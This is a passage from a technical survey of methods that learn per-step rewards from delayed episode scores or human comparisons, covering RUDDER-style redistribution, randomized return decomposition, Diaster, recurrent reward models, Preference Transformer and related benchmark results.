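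If the additive assumption holds, the fitted reward has an advantage over RUDDER when outcomes take a long time to arrive. RUDDER's forecast depends on how the agent will behave later, so it goes out of date when the policy changes. Under the assumption, a grammar lesson's contribution doesn't depend on what the tutor plans to teach next week, so she can keep using marks from courses she taught by older methods, as long as the lessons still have the same effect.

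### Two answers that fit the same totals

Suppose a tutor teaches courses of three lessons. Each lesson covers grammar, vocabulary or conversation, and adds a number of marks that depends only on its type. The tutor has taught only two courses. One had a lesson of each type and earned 6 marks, and the other had three conversation lessons and earned 3. At least two assignments of marks fit both totals. Assignment A gives grammar 4 marks, vocabulary 1 and conversation 1. Assignment B gives grammar 1, vocabulary 4 and conversation 1.

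| Course | Recorded total | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, vocabulary, conversation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Conversation three times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grammar, conversation, conversation | not tried | 6 | 3 |
| Grammar three times | not tried | 12 | 3 |
| Vocabulary three times | not tried | 3 | 12 |

Both assignments fit the records perfectly, but a teacher following A would teach only grammar, while one following B would teach only vocabulary. Another thousand pupils on the same two courses would not help distinguish A from B, because grammar and vocabulary would still always occur together. A single pupil on the third course would be enough if the marks had no noise.

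The table $D$ counts how often each state-action pair (column) occurs in each episode (row). In general, the totals determine every reward only if no weighted combination of the columns, with weights not all zero, is zero in every row. Here the grammar column minus the vocabulary column is zero in both rows. The variation needed to separate the rewards usually has to come from the agent's own behaviour, and an agent that keeps repeating the same behaviour produces nearly identical rows.

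Some ambiguities remain whatever the agent does. In the treasure game from the discussion of RUDDER, one assignment gives a reward of 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. Another gives 0.6 for picking up the key, 0.4 for opening the door and −0.6 for walking past the door with the key. Both give the same total for every possible episode, so they can't be distinguished from totals alone. They are return-equivalent and so have the same best policies, but only the second rewards the agent promptly for picking up the key.

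Explaining away is a problem here too. If the final state shows everything relevant to the score, a function can assign the whole score to the last step with no error, so a perfect fit can leave the reward as delayed as before. Ren and colleagues call the objective ill-posed because there are far fewer labels than steps (a thousand episodes of a thousand steps give a thousand labels for a million steps), and they warn that some solutions minimise the error but do little to guide the policy. The methods below differ mainly in which of the many possible solutions they favour.

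### Equal shares

With no information about which steps mattered, one option is to divide the score equally. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, give each state-action pair the average return of the past trajectories that contain it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G(\tau) \mid (s,a) \in \tau\,]$$

This formula comes from smoothing the agent's objective. The smoothed objective scores a trajectory by the returns of other trajectories that share a state and action with it, rather than by its own return. Optimizing it is the ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the formula as the reward. Dividing by the number of steps gives each step an equal share of the return, which explains the name uniform redistribution.

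Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR) needs no additional network. For a small problem, the program keeps a list of past returns for every state-action pair, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and averages them. In continuous control, an agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so IRCR labels each stored step with the return of its own episode, and the network that estimates action values does the averaging. Gangwani and colleagues tested the small-problem version on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where an episode lasted 150 steps and the only reward was the negative of the final distance to a goal. Over the course of 15,000 episodes, sensible rewards emerged along the diagonal from the start to the goal. Rewards stayed imprecise in the two far corners, which the agent didn't need to visit.

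Equal shares do not generally add up to the recorded scores. In the tutor's records, grammar and vocabulary each receive 2 marks, a third of 6, and conversation receives 1.5, the average of 2 and 1. These rewards add up to 5.5 marks for the first course and 4.5 for the second, but the true totals are 6 and 3. Conversation receives extra credit because it also appears in the higher-scoring course, so RUDDER's guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not carry over. Gangwani and colleagues argue that maximising these rewards should still improve the policy, because they are positively correlated with the returns, but they leave a proof of convergence to future work.

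### Direct least squares

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, minimise the squared error itself. They consider problems with a limited number of states and actions, so that the reward function is just a list of numbers. If $y$ is the list of episode scores and $D$ the table of counts, the solution is

$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top y$$

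The constant $\lambda$ adds a penalty for large rewards, which guarantees a single answer even when the data allow many. With a very small $\lambda$, the tutor's records give 2.5 marks for grammar, 2.5 for vocabulary and 1 for conversation, and the totals now match. The even split between grammar and vocabulary comes from the penalty, since the records contain no evidence about it.

Summing the per-step rewards ignores the order of the steps, so the method can't represent a reward that depends on history unless the state records the relevant history. It also can't handle camera images or robot joint positions directly, because the table would need a column for every possible situation. A neural network can replace the list of rewards in these cases, but using each episode's score then takes a lot of computation, because the program must run the network on every step of the episode to compare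 the summed rewards with that score.

### Random subsets of steps

To reduce this cost, Ren and colleagues estimate the sum from a random sample. Their method, randomized return decomposition (RRD), picks $K$ of an episode's $T$ steps, adds up the predicted rewards for those steps and multiplies by $T/K$. The estimate is right on average, in the same way that a poll of 64 voters gives an unbiased estimate of the vote in a town of 1,000. But squaring the error turns the sampling noise into an extra term in the loss:

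$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathcal{L} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\,T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_t(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within one episode. The term penalises uneven rewards, because a sample of steps from an uneven episode gives a noisy estimate of the sum of its rewards. With $T = 1{,}000$, the factor in front of the variance is a million for $K = 1$, about 14,600 for $K = 64$ and zero for $K = 1{,}000$, which is direct least squares. Ren and colleagues prove that $K = 1$ gives uniform redistribution when all episodes have the same length, so RRD covers the range between the two methods.

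The penalty discourages the useless solution that puts the whole score on the last step. Ren and colleagues tested whether it helps by subtracting an estimate of it from the loss, which leaves plain least squares and takes just as little computation. In most of their tasks this version learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, so the penalty's bias towards even rewards was helpful there.

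It could do harm where a single step decides the outcome. Suppose a successful episode of 1,000 steps scores 1 because of one step, and the model gives that step a reward of $x$ and all others zero. A sample of 64 steps includes the decisive one with a probability of 0.064. The expected loss is

$$1 - 2x + \frac{1000}{64}\,x^2$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.064$. The decisive step receives about a sixteenth of the credit it deserves, while a steady reward of 0.001 per step has no variance and keeps its full size. An agent that had to choose between many small gains and one decisive action would lean too far towards the small gains. Larger samples weaken the effect, but they also cost more computation.

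### Scoring parts of an episode

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, look for a middle way between scoring whole episodes and scoring single steps. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random step $c$ and trains a recurrent network $\hat R$ to score both parts so that the scores add up to the total:

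$$\hat R(\tau_{0:c}) + \hat R(\tau_{c:T}) \approx G(\tau)$$

Each episode provides many training examples, since the cut can fall anywhere, and the network has to divide the score between only two parts. The contribution of a step is then the difference that it makes to the score of the episode so far:

$$\hat R(\tau_{0:t+1}) - \hat R(\tau_{0:t})$$

RUDDER uses similar differences, but its network predicts the final return from the first part of an episode, whereas Diaster's network scores only that part.

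These differences depend on history, so a second network learns their average for each state and action over the histories that lead to that state under the current policy. Lin and colleagues show that if the first network fits well, the action values computed from these averages differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, as in RUDDER. Performance got worse in all four tasks where they tried removing the second network and giving the agent the raw differences. They attribute this to the reward depending on history the agent can't observe.

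The number of cuts determines how finely the method divides the score. With no cuts, the network predicts only totals, while with a cut after every step, it fits a separate reward to each step and doesn't need memory. Lin and colleagues tried 0, 1, 5, 10, 100 and the maximum number of cuts on four tasks. One or five cuts worked best on every task, and neither zero nor the maximum reached an acceptable level on any of them.

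### Walking robots with one score per run

Researchers usually compare these methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control robots that hop, walk or swim. The standard tasks give a reward at every step, mostly for moving forward. To delay the feedback, researchers withhold these rewards and give the agent their sum at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The agent is usually trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for continuous control.

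| Comparison | Runs per method | Methods compared | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwani and colleagues | 5 | IRCR, SAC with the delayed score, reward regression with a transformer network, imitation of the agent's own best episodes | IRCR learned fastest on all tasks |
| Ren and colleagues | 30 | RRD, IRCR, RUDDER and others | RRD generally learned fastest and usually ended with a better policy than IRCR |
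| Lin and colleagues | 5 | Diaster, RRD, IRCR, RUDDER | Diaster learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most of seven tasks and was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup |

The papers present these comparisons as learning curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the sizes of the gaps. The largest gap is between using redistribution and not using it. Gangwani and colleagues found that SAC learned nothing useful from the delayed score alone, and that its performance fell steadily as the delay grew. The differences among the redistribution methods are smaller, and Lin and colleagues say that their own method, Diaster, does not show "an overwhelming superiority". Each method also performed best in the paper that introduced it, and two of the comparisons used five runs per method.

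RUDDER did worse than Diaster on all seven tasks. It also did poorly in Ren and colleagues' own comparison. They suggest this is because predicting a distant return is hard and the predictor needs fresh episodes from the current policy, whereas RRD can reuse old ones. They used samples of 64 steps for RRD. When they tested sizes from 1 to 128, larger samples generally did better, but the gains beyond 64 were marginal except on HalfCheetah, where the robot can't fall over and end the episode early.

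These tasks suit the methods unusually well because researchers built them so that the hidden reward is Markovian and the score is exactly its sum. Progress is also spread over the whole run, so a fast run consists mostly of fast steps, and dividing the score equally among the steps is a reasonable first guess. When Lin and colleagues plotted Diaster's learned rewards against forward movement in four of the tasks, the reward rose almost steadily with the distance covered. A course in which one diagnostic test changes everything that follows would be much harder, as would a score from a judge who remembers only the worst moment.

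### A bag of steps with one label

Early and colleagues, whose key-and-treasure task appeared above, drop the Markovian assumption and keep the squared error. They observe that learning from trajectories with one score each has the same form as multiple instance learning, in which a label belongs to a bag of items and the model has to work out what each item contributed. A trajectory is a bag whose items come in a fixed order and can affect one another. The model must learn the reward, the rule that updates the hidden state, and the hidden state's initial value from the scores.

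They compared four networks:

- The memoryless network predicts a reward from each state and action separately and adds the rewards up. This is direct least squares with a neural network.
- The embedding LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from its final memory. To obtain a reward for each step, Early and colleagues apply the same prediction layer to the memory before and after the step and take the difference.
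- The instance LSTM predicts a reward from its memory at every step, and training fits the sum of these rewards to the return.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but the prediction layer also receives the current state and action directly. The memory then only has to hold what the present moment doesn't show.

On the key task, the mean squared errors for whole returns and for single rewards were as follows.

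| Network | Return error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The embedding LSTM predicted returns best, yet its rewards for single steps were hardly better than those of the network without memory. On another task, Timer, its return error was less than half that of the instance LSTM (3.2 against 7.3), but its reward error was 102 against 0.26, even though true rewards on that task never exceed 1 in size. Early and colleagues suggest that the network does badly because it is trained only on its final prediction, never on the step rewards. Diaster failed in a similar way when Lin and colleagues trained it without any cuts. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that a model has credited the right steps, and when the scores are human judgments, a researcher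 may be able to check only the totals.

### Five tasks that need memory

Four of the tasks last 100 steps and take place on a small square. The agent sees only its position, and the reward for being in the treasure zone depends on something else:

- In Timer, each step in the zone costs 1 until step 50 and earns 1 after that.
- In Moving, the zone slides left and right at a constant speed.
- In Key, the zone pays only after the agent has visited the key.
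- In Charger, each step in a charging area adds 0.02 to a charge with a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone pays the current charge. Ignoring travel time, the best plan is to charge for 50 steps and collect for 50.

The fifth task, Lunar Lander, lasts up to 500 steps. A spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

To train an agent, Early and colleagues place the reward model between the agent and the environment. After every action, the model updates its memory, calculates a reward and adds the memory to the state the agent sees. Just as the agent needed to know whether it had the key, it needs the memory in Charger because its position alone does not show when to stop charging. The memory held just two numbers, and plots of them separated the steps before the agent had the key from those after.

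Agents trained with the skip-connection LSTM came closest to matching those trained with the true reward and true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, agents learned to land with all three recurrent models, but only those using the skip-connection model reliably learned to take off again and hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory may be easier for an agent to use than the true hidden state, and that some errors in the learned reward may happen to help.

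The Lunar Lander result also shows how errors can cancel in a total. The true rewards in this task are never negative, but many of the trained models predicted negative rewards for some steps and offset them with rewards that were too high elsewhere. Models that did this often got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. Early and colleagues added a constraint that discouraged negative predictions, which helped but did not solve the problem. They report results for the best five of ten models, chosen by comparing predicted rewards with the true ones, a comparison that would be impossible if the scores came from people. One remedy they suggest is to penalize the variance of the rewards, which RRD does through sampling.

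All the scores came from programmed reward functions, called oracles. For the four smaller tasks, the training data were 5,000 trajectories of random actions, selected to cover a wide range of outcomes. A separate test simulated careless labelling by swapping the scores of some trajectories. Both kinds of error grew with the share of swapped labels. But except for reward error on Timer, the skip-connection LSTM stayed more accurate than the memoryless network trained on perfect labels until at least 30% of its own labels were wrong.

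Swapped labels only roughly approximate human error. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find it easier to compare two clips or call one good or bad than to give an exact return, and that having people label thousands of trajectories is expensive. People's mistakes also tend to follow patterns, which a model with memory may learn as part of the reward.

In their formulation, the hidden state can affect the reward but not what happens next in the environment. This allows for the mood of an examiner who only watches, but not for a pupil's boredom, which changes how the pupil responds to the next lesson. To account for boredom, the tutor would need a model of the pupil as well as of the score.

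### What totals can teach in theory

Efroni and colleagues bound the regret of an agent that sees only the total score of each episode. Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over $K$ episodes. The analysis assumes that the score is the sum of Markovian rewards between 0 and 1, in a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. If the agent already knows how its actions change the state, regret grows no faster than $SAH\sqrt{K}$, apart from constants and logarithms. Ignoring the logarithms, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on average regret per episode.

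The agent does this by adding a bonus to policies whose visit counts would reduce its uncertainty about the rewards, which leads it to seek the variation that the tutor's records lacked. In the three-lesson example, the measure of uncertainty about the difference between grammar and vocabulary stays at $2/\lambda$ however many pupils take the original two courses. It falls once a pupil takes a course with more grammar than vocabulary.

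When the agent knows how its actions change the state, the bonus is easy to calculate for any one policy. But finding the policy with the highest sum of estimated return and bonus is computationally intractable. A practical version adds random noise to the estimated rewards and acts on the result. The noise also makes the agent explore. When the agent must also learn the effects of its actions, the bound for this version is $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$, so twice as many states would require sixteen times as many episodes for the same guaranteed average shortfall. Efroni and colleagues also consider skipping the reward estimate and adjusting the policy directly from the totals. They warn that where exploration is difficult, the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with $H$.

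An episode's score may also be cruder than a sum of rewards. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study an agent that is told only whether each episode was good or bad. They assume that the probability of an episode being judged good is a logistic function of known trajectory features with unknown weights, and prove that the average shortfall still goes to zero. The features can describe the whole trajectory, so the judgment may depend on history. However, someone must supply features that capture what the judge cares about, whereas a recurrent reward model has to learn them.

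These results concern agents that can choose what to try next. For data that have already been collected, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares outcome supervision, which gives one score per trajectory, with process supervision, which scores every step. It proves that outcome supervision needs more data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the states and actions the new policy would visit.

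This condition is much weaker than requiring the records to cover whole trajectories. Suppose the records contain a hundred independent coin-flip choices, and a new policy always takes the first option. Each of its choices is only twice as common as in the records, but its complete sequence of choices is $2^{100}$ times as common, and would almost certainly never appear in the records. If the score is a sum, the learner doesn't need to see that sequence, because it can estimate the effect of each choice from all the episodes and add the effects up. Similarly, the tutor could use the 1,600 pupils she needed to compare two openings to evaluate all her other decisions too, if she varied them independently.

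The tutor's three-lesson records fail this test even though they include every type of lesson, because she never chose grammar without also choosing vocabulary. A policy that made a fresh choice each day would eventually have chosen one without the other. Historical records often lack such variation because people tend to follow routines and combine measures they believe work well together.

Polynomial growth can also require a lot of data. A factor of $H^2$, for example, would mean ten thousand times as much data for an episode of a hundred steps. A simulator might produce that overnight, but a tutor who waits sixty days for each mark would need an enormous number of pupils at the same time.

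## Preference Transformer: weighting the moments behind a human comparison

Preference Transformer, by Kim and colleagues, learns rewards from comparisons. It drops two assumptions they criticised in the standard model, that rewards are Markovian and that every step has equal weight. Instead, it bases each step's reward on the history so far and gives each step an importance weight, which is its share in the judgment of the whole segment.

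### Rewards from the past, weights from the whole segment

The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It uses attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence, and learns how much each position should contribute. A causal transformer first processes a segment's states and actions. "Causal" means that its output for step $t$, a vector $x_t$, depends only on steps 1 to $t$.

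A second attention layer turns each $x_t$ into a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$. Since $x_t$ contains nothing from later steps, neither does the reward. The inner product of $q_i$ and $k_t$ determines how strongly step $i$ draws on step $t$. The softmax function converts these products into positive shares that add up to 1, and the importance weight of step $t$ is its average share over all $H$ steps of the segment:

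$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_t\rangle}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{\langle q_i, k_{t'}\rangle}}$$

This layer is bidirectional, so the weight of a step can depend on what happens afterwards. A robot's stumble might get a large weight if the robot then falls and a small one if it recovers. The weighted sum of the rewards takes the place of the plain sum in the comparison model:

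$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t, \qquad P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S^1 - S^0)}}$$

Training fits the rewards and the weights together, using only the recorded choices.

A segment of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 5 and weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 scores 4, so it beats a segment that scores 3 with a probability of 0.73. With equal weights it would score 1.67 and the probability would be 0.21, so the large weight on the last step changes which segment is predicted to win.

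Other combinations fit the same choice, such as rewards of 0, 0 and 10 with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which also score 4. A strong reaction to one moment can therefore appear in the model as a large reward, a large weight or some of each. Only the weight can change with later events, but the training objective does not determine how the model divides a reaction between the two.

### An average instead of a total

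Because the weights sum to 1, the score of a segment is a weighted average of its rewards. Suppose one segment earns a reward of 2 at each of two steps and another earns 2 at each of four. Their totals are 4 and 8, so the standard model predicts that people choose the longer segment 98% of the time. Preference Transformer gives both a score of 2 and predicts an even split.

Kim and colleagues describe their formula as a generalisation of the standard one, which it matches when every weight is 1. The attention layer can't produce such weights, but with weights of $1/H$ and rewards $H$ times as large, their formula makes the same predictions as the standard one for segments of equal length. All the segments in their experiments had 100 steps, so this limit to equal lengths didn't matter. It would matter if a judge compared a short course of lessons with a long one.

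Comparisons between segments of equal length also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 1 to every reward raises both scores by 1 and leaves the predicted preference unchanged, but it can change what an agent does. If an episode can end early, an extra reward at every step encourages the agent to keep going, and an extra penalty encourages it to finish. Kim and colleagues rescale the learned rewards using the best and worst returns in the data, which they say makes training more stable. This rescaling then sets the zero point, rather than human preferences.

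### What the agent receives

At each step of the agent's training, the program feeds the last 100 steps into the model and gives the agent the newest reward $\hat r_t$ without multiplying it by its weight. The weights therefore affect the agent only through what the reward model learns.

This can make the agent prefer behaviour that people reject. Suppose the segment above, with rewards 0, 0 and 5, is compared with one that earns 3 at every step. The second scores 3 whatever its weights are, so the model predicts that people choose the first 73% of the time. An agent that adds up the rewards gets 5 from the first and 9 from the second, so it learns to produce the second. Unlike RUDDER, Preference Transformer does not constrain its rewards to add up to the judgment they came from, and it leaves the use of the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

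Giving the agent the unweighted reward is practical because that reward is available at once, while the weight depends on the rest of the segment. However, the fixed window limits the model's memory to 100 steps. The model cannot take into account a key the agent picked up before then unless the current state shows it. A window of 100 steps would cover the tutor's whole course of about a hundred decisions, but in these experiments it lasts three seconds, according to Kim and colleagues.

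The agents had no memory, although their rewards depended on history. Early and colleagues had found that an agent also needs access to the hidden state that determines such rewards. Kim and colleagues tried something similar by adding the previous step's predicted reward to the state, but the average score on four maze tasks fell from 49.35 to 37.79. They suspect the cause was the learning algorithm, whose settings other researchers had tuned for Markovian problems. A single past reward also carries little information about a hundred steps.

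### Tests with the researchers' own judgments

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three groups of simulated tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must navigate to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, the Hopper and Walker2d robots must move forward. In Robosuite, a robot arm must lift a cube or move a can into a bin. The agents learned only from recorded trajectories, using the implicit Q-learning (IQL) algorithm.

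The researchers themselves compared random pairs of segments and could declare a tie. They made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, with 100 for each medium maze and 1,000 for each large one. They report at most ten minutes of human time for most tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 500 comparisons they made for some of those tasks. That would leave 1.2 seconds to judge each pair of three-second clips.

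The table gives averages over four tasks in each group, with eight runs per task. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For Robosuite, the figures are percentage success rates. The recurrent model is the LSTM of Early and colleagues, adapted to comparisons.

| Tasks | True reward | Markovian model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
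| AntMaze | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Locomotion | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robosuite | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

Preference Transformer's advantage is large on AntMaze, although it scored only 20 on the hardest maze dataset, where the true reward gave a score of 44. Most of the gap in locomotion comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, on which Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the Markovian model 11.6. On the other three locomotion datasets, Preference Transformer averaged 83.5, the Markovian model 79.4 and the recurrent model 75.3. On Robosuite, Preference Transformer leads the Markovian model by less than two points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

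These results do not isolate the effect of the importance weights, because the recurrent model that lacks them also uses a different kind of network. Kim and colleagues do show that the weights rise sharply at plausible moments, such as when the ant turns towards the goal or flips onto its back. The learned reward instead rises as the ant approaches the goal and falls when it flips. These are selected examples, so they show that the weights can capture such moments, but not how often they do.

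Kim and colleagues found clearer evidence for the value of history when they trained Hopper to do two backflips in each jump. They used 300 human comparisons, collected in three rounds while the agent was learning. An agent with a Markovian reward model failed to learn the double backflip. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, which its current position doesn't show.

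### Human labels and scripted labels

Many studies replace people with a script that picks whichever segment has the larger total reward, as programmed for the task. The script weights every step equally and ignores history, so the standard model's assumptions hold exactly. If Preference Transformer did better only because it models human judgment, its advantage should disappear when the script supplies the preferences.

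On AntMaze, Preference Transformer still led with scripted labels, scoring about 50 against 39 for the recurrent model and 26 for the Markovian model. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history lets the model produce a reward that guides the agent better, even when the labels come from a Markovian reward. So at least part of the AntMaze result probably has little to do with how people judge. On locomotion with scripted labels, the recurrent model did best, scoring 86 against 80 for each of the others.

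Human and scripted labels often differed for the same pair of segments. In one example, the scripted label favored an ant that was closer to the goal, while the human preferred the other ant because the first had flipped over. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted labels can be misleading. But this disagreement does not show that modeling human preferences requires a non-Markovian reward, because the ant's current state shows whether it is on its back, and a better Markovian reward could penalize that.

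The human labels also depended on the instructions, which told the judge to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. A high importance weight at the moment of a fall may therefore reflect this rule as much as a natural tendency to remember striking events.

### Peaks, endings and duration

That tendency is well documented in psychology. Kim and colleagues cite an essay by Daniel Kahneman on how people evaluate past experiences. According to the peak-end rule, people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. Its duration has little effect, which psychologists call duration neglect.

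In an experiment published by Kahneman and colleagues in 1993, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. A later study of colonoscopy patients found that their memory of the pain correlated with its intensity at the peak and in the final minutes, and was almost unrelated to the length of the procedure.

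A weighted average can reproduce this pattern. If each second of the coldest water counts as −8 and each second of the slightly warmer water as −6, the short trial totals −480 and the long one −660, so adding up the rewards ranks the short trial higher. The averages are −8 and about −7.3, so averaging them ranks the long trial higher, as most participants did. Extra weight on the final seconds would raise the long trial's average further.

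If people judge a clip mostly by its ending and the reward model assumes equal weights, it may wrongly raise the rewards of whatever tends to happen at the end. Including people's weights in the comparison model helps explain their labels, but using those weights to train an agent could encourage it to improve the ending rather than its behavior as a whole. Similarly, a tutor whose pupils rated her courses by the last lesson could raise her ratings by saving her best material for that lesson, without teaching them any more.

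Some moments deserve a large weight because of their consequences. A robot that walks well for two seconds and then falls has failed, and a judge is right to concentrate on the fall. Correcting the weights therefore requires distinguishing moments that mattered from those that were merely memorable. Preference Transformer discards all its weights when it trains the agent, which removes both kinds of emphasis, but the correction is only partial because the rewards may still reflect some of that emphasis.

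Researchers could help separate the two by showing the same moment in the middle of one clip and at the end of another, or by asking for a rating at each moment as well as an overall judgment. It is unclear how far results about pain apply to people who watch a robot for three seconds, since they feel no pain and have little time to forget what they saw.

### A larger test with crowd workers

The judges in the original experiments were experts who knew the tasks and had designed the model. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, who made 2,000 comparisons for each task. Each clip lasted four seconds in the locomotion and maze tasks and just over three seconds in Adroit, a group of tasks for a robotic hand. The researchers gave the workers examples with explanations and discarded the labels of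 those who disagreed too often with experts.

They then compared a Markovian reward model with their own version of Preference Transformer, using three algorithms that learn from recorded data (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). They averaged the scores over three runs per task.

| Tasks | IQL, Markovian | IQL, transformer | CQL, Markovian | CQL, transformer | TD3BC, Markovian | TD3BC, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
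| Locomotion | 73.29 | 69.09 | 50.14 | 55.65 | 51.86 | 71.76 |
| AntMaze | 55.94 | 56.12 | 37.06 | 50.14 | 23.75 | 25.43 |
| Adroit | 49.33 | 54.08 | 40.20 | 42.22 | 1.83 | 5.62 |

The transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it is more stable and performs better overall, especially when the task's own reward is sparse. They suggest that it captures key events similarly to human judgment.

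But with IQL, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues used, the transformer's large advantage on AntMaze disappeared in the new experiments. On the four maze datasets that both teams tested, the transformer averaged 51, close to its original 49, while the Markovian model rose from 20 to 52. The Markovian model had more comparisons to learn from this time, and Yuan and colleagues combined three Markovian networks to make the rewards more stable but used only one transformer. Preference Transformer may therefore need fewer labels, or the original Markovian baseline may have been weak. The two experiments differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

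Hopper medium-replay, which accounted for most of the original locomotion gap, produced the opposite result. With crowd labels and IQL, the Markovian model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. A single dataset can evidently shift these averages in favor of either model.

Yuan and colleagues also asked people directly which moments mattered. Workers marked the key points in recordings of an agent moving through a maze, and a network learned to predict the nearest key point. The agent then received that point as an intermediate goal. The average score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in a medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in a large one. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because there were only three runs each, with wide variation between them. Still, asking for key moments avoids inferring them from a choice between whole clips.

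### Importance from a model of the environment

Importance weights can also come from a source other than the comparisons. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a transformer to predict what happens next in the environment. They then measure how much attention the network gives to each earlier step of a segment when it predicts the segment's final state. They assume that the steps most useful for this prediction are also the ones people notice when they judge a segment.

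Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses these attention weights $\alpha_t$ to redistribute the predicted return $\hat G$, the sum of the rewards that the model currently assigns to the segment. It adds a penalty to the usual comparison loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\,\hat G\big)^2$$

If the predicted return is 4 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the targets for the three rewards are 0.4, 0.4 and 3.2. The agent receives these rewards, so the importance weights affect its training directly, unlike in Preference Transformer. The reward model can be a simple Markovian network, because only the model of the environment needs to be a transformer.

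The targets all have the same sign as the predicted return, so if the robot stumbles in an otherwise good segment and the stumble has the largest weight, the stumble's target is a large positive reward. Only the comparison loss can correct this, through other segments where stumbling led people to choose the alternative.

In tests with scripted labels, Hindsight PRIOR reached 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward in MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 56% for PEBBLE, the Markovian method it builds on. On a set of locomotion tasks, Hindsight PRIOR reached 59% of the true-reward agent's return and PEBBLE reached 48%. In one task, opening a window, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% wrong labels did better than PEBBLE with perfect labels. Dividing the predicted return equally among the steps gave results similar to PEBBLE's, so the attention weights seem to help.

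These tests show that the weights help to recover a programmed reward, but they can't show whether the weights match human attention, because the script counted every step equally. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may find different states important, and leave a comparison with human attention to future work. They also didn't test their method against Preference Transformer, which they criticise for its complexity and for not having been extended to agents that learn online. However, Kim and colleagues trained the double backflip online, which is a counterexample to the second criticism.

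### Wrong labels and new tasks

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the number of labels each task requires by transferring comparisons from one robot task to another. It matches trajectories across the two tasks by how each relates to the others in its own task, then uses people's judgments of the matched trajectories to infer which of two new ones they would prefer. Preference Transformer can learn from these inferred labels, but some of them will be wrong. A reversed label pushes the rewards for that pair in the wrong direction, so *PEARL* trains the network to predict an average and a variance for each reward, where a large variance means the reward is uncertain.

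*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a transformer whose input includes one preferred and one rejected trajectory, which it uses to estimate the reward for any state and action. Unlike Preference Transformer, it takes its history from these labelled examples rather than from the agent's current episode, so this design alone would not allow the reward for the second backflip to depend on the first.

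### Judging decisions by regret

All of these methods explain a preference by what happens within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people also consider where the clip begins and what is likely to follow it. Their model uses regret, which here measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_H$ is

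$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_H)\Big]$$

The model predicts the choice between two segments by applying the same logistic function as before, but to the difference in the segments' regret. The segment with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

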